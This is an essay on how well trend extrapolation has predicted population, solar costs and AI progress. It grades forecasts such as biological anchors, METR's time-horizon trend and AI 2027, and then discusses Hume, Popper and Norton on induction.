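By 1987, however, the trend had already broken. The population grew by 25% between 1974 and 1987, while the equation predicted 32%. This slowdown was not visible in the totals alone, because the population had started the period well above the curve and the gap took years to close. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population fell behind the equation around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. Much of the disagreement may come from whether the comparison uses population size or growth rate, which slows first.

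The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out.

A population grows when births exceed deaths, and the acceleration of the previous two centuries came mostly from falling deaths. Better food, sanitation and an understanding of germs kept more children alive, while families went on having many. But death rates can only fall so far, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that specialists already understood this in 1960. Population totals from the time of Christ to 1958 look the same whether growth comes from ever-better cooperation, as von Foerster and colleagues supposed, or from a fall in mortality that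 can happen only once.

Anyone could also have worked out from the equation that the curve had to fail before 2026. By 2022 the equation required the population to grow by 20% a year, which would take one birth for every five people even if nobody died. But a forecaster could not have used this argument to tell whether the curve would fail in 1965 or 2005, and the specialists who understood the cause didn't get the numbers right either.

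Von Foerster did not expect the population to literally become infinite, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He and his students wanted people to prevent runaway growth by cutting the birth rate roughly in half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). They had made a projection rather than a forecast, a distinction they discussed in a 1962 reply to their critics, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

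### Fitting the same curve again

The physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with six more decades of data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N because hyperbolic growth, N = C/(t₀ − t), then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at t₀.

Between about 1800 and 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date. But the pattern doesn't hold for all of history, though von Foerster and colleagues had assumed it did. Growth was much slower before about 1700, and Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the older pattern had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the real number. After 2000, the points bend away from the line and never reach zero.

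Older extrapolations could also have been too high. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the preceding age would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. Forecasters who extrapolated from different dates in the past two thousand years would therefore have predicted far too many people or far too few.

Yakovenko's new curve follows the old one until close to 2030, but then it peaks at 8.23 billion and declines instead of rising to infinity. It fits the whole period from 1700 to 2023 well, and on a web page updated in February 2026 Yakovenko still gives 2030 as the peak year. But the curve implies about 8.17 billion people in 2026, and the current figure is about 8.3 billion, already above the predicted maximum. Part of the difference may arise because Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's.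 The forecast also has the same weakness as the original. Its peak comes from a formula that physicists use to avoid infinities, and the fit doesn't include birth or death rates. The UN's demographers, who do use those rates, expect a peak in the mid-2080s.

### Expecting a trend to end too soon

Assuming that a trend will end soon can also lead to bad forecasts. Demographers in the 1960s had good reasons to expect population growth to slow, and it eventually did, but for two decades an equation with an absurd conclusion predicted population more accurately than they did.

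Official forecasts of solar power went wrong in a similar way. For many years the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published scenarios in which annual solar installations soon levelled off, while actual installations kept growing. The agency says its scenarios are also projections, which work out the effects of policies that governments have adopted or announced. But policies tended to become more generous and panels cheaper, and a projection that assumes little change in either will keep predicting a plateau. Under Wright's law, someone who expects installations to level off will also expect costs to fall more slowly, which makes the plateau look more plausible.

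Solar costs show how hard it is to recognise the end of a trend while it is happening. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. But it rose for several years in the 2000s, when materials became expensive. Nagy and colleagues, using data up to 2009, reported that the industry thought the rise would be short-lived, and they based their own forecast on the long-run trend. They forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The upper end of the 2030 range, about two decades ahead, is 27 times the lower end.

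### How often do trends jump?

A trend can also fail when progress suddenly outpaces it. Explosives improved gradually for centuries, and then in 1945 the first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy for their weight as earlier explosives.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases of abrupt progress to judge whether AI might make a similar leap. Its researchers collected suggested examples, searched for data on related measures, and calculated how fast each measure had been improving beforehand. They expressed each jump as the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by one unit a year and an invention added 50 units at once, the jump was about 50 years.

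Grace (2020) reports that, across 37 technological trends, ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another five produced between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events seemed to beat the trend by at least ten years, but on less solid data. A later forum post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, quotes AI Impacts' figure that 32% of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps.

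The 32% figure probably overstates the chance that any given trend will jump. AI Impacts (2015) warns that it didn't choose its trends at random. It started from suggestions of abrupt progress, so its sample probably contains too many jumps. The same forum post describes a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. Its author guessed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or about 8% of the technologies.

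Some of the records also cover long periods. If a typical record covers a century and a third of trends have one large jump in that time, a trend's chance of a large jump in any one decade is about 4%. A forecaster could reasonably ignore this risk over a few years, but not over several decades.

Farmer and Lafond's data also contain sudden changes in trend, so their hindcast errors already include the effect of these breaks. They concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is compatible with the AI Impacts study, partly because AI Impacts searched for jumps, while Farmer and Lafond used the records that were available. The studies also used different kinds of measures. A single invention can sharply increase the power of the strongest explosive, whereas the average cost of a product usually changes only as factories adopt new methods. The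 benchmark score of the best AI model is more like the explosives record, since one new model can raise it suddenly.

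## How well have trends predicted AI so far?

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened. The most famous ones predict the year human-level AI will arrive. By most definitions it hasn't arrived yet, so we can only judge whether those forecasts look early or late. Forecasts of test scores and revenue get less attention but are much easier to grade.

### A year for human-level AI

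In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, or one to two at twice the pace. This trend was based on researchers' impressions of a period when most of them did not use today's methods. Within months, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and similar networks soon took over one subfield after another. At the rate Hanson found, AI would have come only another 4 to 7% of the way between 2012 and 2026, a figure few people would accept after watching it go from labelling photographs to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

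The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted faster progress in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He extended the growth in how much computing a dollar buys and concluded that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. That date now looks reasonable, but an intermediate forecast failed. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by about 2019, but a $1,000 graphics card that year managed roughly a thousandth of that. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, it will be partly because companies made up for the slower hardware improvement by spending billions of dollars on data centers.

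Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 got most of its inputs about right and still produced a date that looks decades late. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to guess how much computation it would take to train AGI. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. The waiting time follows from these two numbers:

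years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median date was about 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares her inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she roughly foresaw the boom in data centers. She left out longer training runs, which had a small effect. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. She expected methods to improve by 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%, a tripling.

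Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered it because she expected slower progress towards AGI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim at AGI. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other in the model.

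A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose that AGI requires a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run of 2020. Training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, AGI would take about 12 years. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year and AGI would take 18 years. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore explains a delay of several years, but not a date as late as 2053. Cotra also assumed that spending would grow more slowly after the mid-2020s, which made the forecast date later still.

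*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the anchors themselves are at fault, because the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs and Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can check that until somebody builds AGI. The corrected figure for algorithmic progress is not very solid either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year, but its results for different families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

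### The seven-month line

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and its later measurements are a test of that trend. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and extends it at two rates, METR's headline doubling time of seven months and the four-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues noted in 2024 models as a possible speed-up.

| Date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
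|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| April 2026 | 4 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours or more |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month doubling trend was too low at every date. In April 2026 Lee could not tell whether the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 was real or a statistical artifact, but even the low end of METR's interval for that model was above the trend line. The line would have reached a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2028, about 16 months after AI did. METR originally forecast a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). That forecast also looks too late, because the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028 even if the doubling time went back to seven months.

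The four-month rate did well, although it was based on only about a year of models. But Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts for other technologies, and one success over 21 months doesn't overturn their result. The last row of the table is the least certain, because METR estimated most of the human times for its longest tasks.

In late 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026 (*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*). Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly that level in spring 2026, more than half a year early (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

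Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made two predictions for 2026 in a blog post of September 2025. He expected AI to work on its own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year, based on METR's trend. Opus 4.6 reached that level about four months early, if the prediction is read as a 50% time horizon. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of the year, based on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of their peers in 44 occupations. In December 2025, graders on that test judged the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the professional's in about 71% of comparisons. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI a year later, however, none of six newer models did work that met the organisation's standard for its own staff, so it is disputed whether the second prediction was right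 about expert work outside the test.

Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast on an early version of the capabilities index. They fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. This forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the worst cutoff date for a forecaster, because the first reasoning models appeared immediately afterwards, and every model that then set a new record was a reasoning model.

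Whether the miss was slight depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found in retrospect that the index rose by about 0.35 units a year before the spring of 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolated the older rate would have been about a third of a unit too low after a year, roughly a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By their formula for converting index scores into time horizons, the same error makes the predicted horizon about 3.5 times too short.

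### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic announced that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defined the term in an essay as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can run as millions of copies. In its accompanying advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which makes the forecast harder to grade.

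Redwood Research gave this a probability of about 6%. To make the forecast testable, it worked backwards from March 2027 to the milestones that AI would have to pass on the way, and compared them with its own expectations from trends. The schedule required AI to succeed more than half the time at these tasks inside an AI company:

- by March 2026, tasks that take an engineer a day
- by June 2026, tasks that take two weeks
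- by September 2026, tasks that take many months
- by December 2026, virtually all research engineering

Redwood's median expectation was that December 2026 would look like what the schedule described for March 2026. In OpenAI's October data on its own researchers' requests, agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. On this measure, they have so far fallen short of even the schedule's first milestone.

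Redwood was also wrong. Its forecast for METR's benchmark was too slow, and its forecast for work inside companies was apparently too fast. It had assumed that the horizon on a company's own tasks would be about half the benchmark horizon, which would now mean about 20 hours. OpenAI's figures imply roughly two hours, though OpenAI and METR estimate human working time differently. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later Redwood Research post, acknowledges another error by its author. He had expected AI's horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times.

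Amodei had also forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025. Redwood judged that this hadn't happened by that autumn, and that the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff said at the time that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

The main forecast has not been settled yet. Redwood would call it clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people do at a computer. In 2026, AI did one of the things on Amodei's list, proving unsolved mathematical theorems.

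### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In *AI 2027*, companies automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario contains dozens of details that nobody could get from a trend. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a coauthor of the scenario, put the chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%. But the scenario also makes numerical predictions, which its authors have graded.

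In February 2026 they gave each number a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%, with large differences between measures:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
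- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon was on pace with the curve that the authors had meant to publish. It was at 66% of the pace of the curve on their original chart, which contained a mistake.

The overall grade is an average across categories of predictions, and it depends on that choice. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

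In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old predictions, including the one for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. The least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. The Chinese government also hadn't merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in the story.

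In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even in the fastest version of their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by then was less than 4%. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people had not expected the result.

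AI progress is probably still behind the scenario on time horizons. In February its authors expected a central trajectory at the scenario's pace to reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, its 80% horizon is seven to ten hours. Progress can be more than a year behind a scenario on one measure and five months ahead of it on another.

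The authors did not all predict the scenario's dates, either. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model behind the scenario gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he had added time for anything the model might have left out. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he and his colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

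### Panels, tournaments and trend lines

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would be a year later. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
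|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
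| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of benchmarks, given how far the scores had to move. Some were easier to make because OpenAI announced its o3 model late in 2024, before many people had answered. That raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to almost 72%. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people gave and concluded that many forecasters had not extended the existing trend. These forecasters thought the test was hard, or that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on hacking.

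The forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. Many extrapolated revenue growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

Professional forecasters and experts have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave on average a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. In one of the institute's later surveys, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What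 Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results published soon after the survey closed, including GPT-5.2's, already showed that the forecast was much too low.

Expert opinion about human-level AI is even less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The date for AI to automate all human labour moved from 2164 to 2116, though one might expect the two dates to be close. Changing the wording of a question could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Someone with a reliable method wouldn't change a forecast by 13 years after one more year of evidence, unless that evidence was extraordinary.

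Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, analyzed an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks there. But they had overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In the AI Digest's survey, forecasters underestimated revenue. Economic forecasts have therefore missed in both directions, so always adjusting them upwards wouldn't fix them.

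Trends generally predicted benchmark scores a year or two ahead better than opinion did in these comparisons, although few of the comparisons tested a trend line and a panel on exactly the same question. METR's seven-month doubling trend was too slow, but it implied that AI would complete month-long software tasks by about 2030, at a time when many experts expected much less.

### Why some misses were too slow and others too fast

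Most of the forecasts that were too slow assumed that an old rate would continue, but growth accelerated. Examples are Hanson's forecast, Cotra's figure for algorithms, METR's seven-month doubling time and Ho and colleagues' hindcast. Most of the forecasts that were too fast depended on something besides the trend, such as hardware matching the brain or companies handing over most of their work. Even a correct forecast of a score doesn't establish how soon people will use the ability, how many will notice it or what governments will do about it.

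In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms and argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open. The wrong one, that freely available models would fall behind and fade away, did not come from extending a trend.

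People who forecast AI well one year ahead can still be wrong about the next twenty. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421, a few years after publishing a median date that now looks decades too late. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

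### How much the record can show

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. If fifty people each name a different year for AGI between 2000 and 2050, one of them will seem to have foreseen it, and the other 49 will mostly be forgotten. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 is famous partly because it hasn't yet been proven wrong. A fairer test is to grade everything a forecaster predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Most of these forecasts were about events within the next twelve months, so the success rate doesn't measure how well extrapolating trends works.

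The same bias can affect the choice of trend. METR's chart became well known because its points lay close to a straight line, but researchers have plotted a great many measures of AI, and some will look straight by luck. Redwood Research raised this worry in 2025 and added that the trend had been used to make predictions for only a short time. The trend has stayed exponential in the year since, though it has become steeper, but it has still been tested for only 21 months since METR published it. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts in the field have resolved so far to show whether forecasters' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

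Agreement between trends is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the fit is even tighter with Anthropic's index. A new model that does well on one measure nearly always does well on the other, so predicting both correctly counts as roughly one success. Forecast errors overlap too, because reasoning models pushed both measures above their trend lines at the same time.

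Forecasts that look independent can rely on the same model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up engineers, and company revenue. The three dates were close, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But all three methods used the same model of how fast effective compute grows, and the revenue method assumed that revenue rises with the capabilities index. The forecasters also conceded that they might have unintentionally chosen their numbers to fit what they already believed. Even with a shared model, their individual medians for automated coding differed, at November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

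## Can a trend support a prediction if development might stop?

All the AI forecasts graded so far covered periods when companies kept developing AI, so we can't use their record to judge how forecasts fare when development stops. A war, a law or a shortage of money might stop it, and anyone who extends a trend line for ten years assumes that nothing will. Whether that assumption is justified is a special case of the philosophical problem of induction.

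### Hume's problem

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles people to expect the future to resemble the past. He argued that we learn the laws of nature only by experience. Without past observations to consult, we could only make up an answer about what an unfamiliar object will do. But all experience is of the past, so we need a further argument to draw conclusions about the future.

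According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume thought that only two kinds of argument could be used to show that the future will resemble the past, and that both fail. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, reaches conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction, but we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course tomorrow. A probable argument relies on experience, so it already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

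The best-known illustration of this problem is in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have benefited from a subtler idea of how uniform nature is.

Hume's problem gives no special reason to distrust AI trends, because it applies to every prediction. Someone who says that AI will level off because earlier technologies did is also reasoning from the past to the future, as is someone who drives over a bridge because it held yesterday. Russell's remark is more helpful because his chicken had a long and perfect record of being fed but didn't know why the man was feeding it. Some regularities support predictions better than others, and the difference seems to depend on what we know about their causes.

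### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which happened over a particular stretch of time. The statement "METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025" describes six years of history, and it will remain true whatever happens next.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces Popper's example of a thread. Suppose it is a law that every thread of a certain structure breaks under a load of more than one pound. To predict that this thread will break, we also need to know that it has that structure and that somebody has hung a two-pound weight on it. Popper called such facts initial conditions. If nobody hangs up the weight, the law still holds, but the thread doesn't break.

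Trends also depend on initial conditions, which people easily forget. Karl Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper pointed out that we should hardly expect this trend to persist in a population that is shrinking fast. He used the name "historicists" for people who claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. He accused them of believing in "absolute trends" that need no conditions, and thought they lacked imagination. He recommended that they keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear.

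World population growth, for example, sped up only while death rates fell and families stayed large. Anyone who had looked for those conditions could have imagined either one changing.

Astronomers can unconditionally predict eclipses centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that they can do so only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Empty space separates it from anything that might disturb it, so the conditions stay the same. AI development is not isolated from outside disturbances, and it does not repeat an earlier pattern.

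Jordan (1963) argues in *Philosophy and Ideology* that a forecaster cannot say how long a trend will last by listing the conditions it depends on, because the forecaster can never be sure of having found them all. This is right if it means that the forecaster cannot be certain. But a forecaster who does not know what a trend depends on can still have a reasonable idea of how often such forecasts go wrong. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies without listing any conditions, and their errors grew fairly regularly the further ahead they forecast.

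### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper also had an argument against predicting history at all, and AI looks like an especially good target for it, because progress in AI consists largely of new knowledge. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from the book's preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
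2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper briefly defended this step by arguing that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow, since anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. McDonough illustrates the consequences with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the limits of the food supply, but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling births.

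Critics have made two objections to the second step. Some say that people can have a general idea of a discovery without knowing the details. At the beginning of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions this objection but prefers a more direct one, that Popper's argument is true only by definition. He defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so it follows trivially that we don't have it. A professor could argue in the same way that students will get some exam questions wrong, because they can't know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably continue to shape history, and objects only that Popper hasn't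 proved this by logic.

A forecaster can predict that a score will rise without knowing which discovery will raise it. Early in 2024, hardly anyone outside the AI companies could have described how a reasoning model works. Yet someone who extended METR's trend line for a year from then would have been roughly right, and if anything too low. Insurers similarly predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. When progress comes from many improvements found by thousands of people, the total can grow steadily even though no one can predict each improvement.

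The reply is weaker when progress depends on one particular discovery, such as a learning method as good as the brain's, which Erdil thinks AI companies lack. A steady total also doesn't show when a discovery is about to change the growth rate, as reasoning models did.

Forecasters who refuse to extrapolate still have to predict future knowledge. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rejected forecasts based on the growth of computing power because he thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. His doubt about the next three decades was itself a prediction that the missing ideas would come slowly. In 2012, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with a kind of program that had existed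 for decades, and its success owed a great deal to more data and faster chips.

Popper's argument regains some force because people react to predictions, so their beliefs about a trend are among the conditions it depends on. McDonough observes that Marx, by publishing his theory of how capitalism would collapse, taught capitalists what to change to prevent it. Forecasts of AI can also affect what they predict. If capabilities seem certain to keep improving, they attract the investment that keeps them improving. A government may interrupt the trend if it seems to lead to disaster.

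As McDonough notes, Popper allowed that an economic theory may predict certain developments under certain conditions. One forecast of this kind is that AI will complete month-long software tasks within two years if companies keep expanding their computing power at the present rate.

### Facts that license an inference

Popper leaves open what makes one trend a better basis for prediction than another. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, offers an answer. He compares two inferences:

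- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The two inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first without hesitation, and the second is bad. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such a difference would have solved the problem of induction.

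According to Norton, a fact about chemistry, rather than a general rule of reasoning, separates the two inferences. Bismuth is an element, and samples of the same element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" names a family of mixtures, so we can learn little about one sample from another. Norton calls a fact of this kind a material postulate, and argues that every good inductive inference is justified by such a fact. A postulate may have exceptions, since a few elements, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points. People may also rely on a postulate without knowing it. Before the late eighteenth century, chemists could hardly tell which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. Once they had learned which substances were elements and compounds, they could generalise safely from very few samples, though they had learned no new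 logic. Norton considers Goodman's "grue" emeralds a closely related puzzle, and on his theory facts about the stones, rather than a rule, would again favour "green".

Extrapolating METR's chart to predict next year's time horizon is justified only if, roughly, the inputs to AI progress keep growing about as fast as they did while the line was rising, and a given increase in inputs keeps producing about the same increase in ability. The prediction is only as good as the evidence for these assumptions. Companies have to order chips and build data centers well before they train a model on them, so that evidence is much better for the next year or two than for the 2040s.

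The comparison with wax also suggests that the trend is a better guide to checkable software tasks than to AI capability in general. Checkable software tasks are fairly uniform, and the same trend has held from tasks that take two seconds to tasks that take a working week. "AI capability", like wax, is a single name for a mixture. For example, METR's method gives far shorter horizons when an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

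The main advantage of Norton's theory for a forecaster is that it ties the risk of an extrapolation to specific assumptions that someone can check. For example, whether companies will keep multiplying their training compute by 3.6 each year until 2028 depends on money, factories and electricity, and a forecaster can look for evidence about these. The general question of how reliable extrapolation is has no useful answer, because reliability depends on what one extrapolates. Unlike a gut feeling about 2053, Cotra's report on biological anchors split its forecast into separate assumptions, so others could later see that the one about the rate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong.

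Norton thinks his theory also makes Hume's problem less serious. If a general rule licensed all induction, we would need another rule to justify that one, and so on without end, and no scientist has ever justified an inference that way. On Norton's view, we justify an inference by citing a fact, which we learned from other facts, which we learned from others again. He admits that nobody has shown how these chains end, and that they might turn out to be circular. But scientists routinely trace them back, and people who disagree about AI usually reach facts they agree on long before the chain ends.

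*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues, against Norton, that the main disputes about induction are over standards and aims, which facts alone cannot settle. Two AI forecasters who agree on every fact about chips and spending may still disagree about whether two recent years should count for more than the five before them. They may also want different things from a forecast. Someone who wants the most accurate date will draw one line, and someone who wants to avoid being caught unprepared will draw a steeper one, as METR did when it set an upper bound for OpenAI's next six months.

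### Predictions with the condition written in

Some of the most ambitious predictions about technology are explicitly conditional. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that funding one field rather than another may change the order in which capabilities arrive, but as instruments and understanding improve, even a neglected technology becomes easy enough to develop with a tiny effort.

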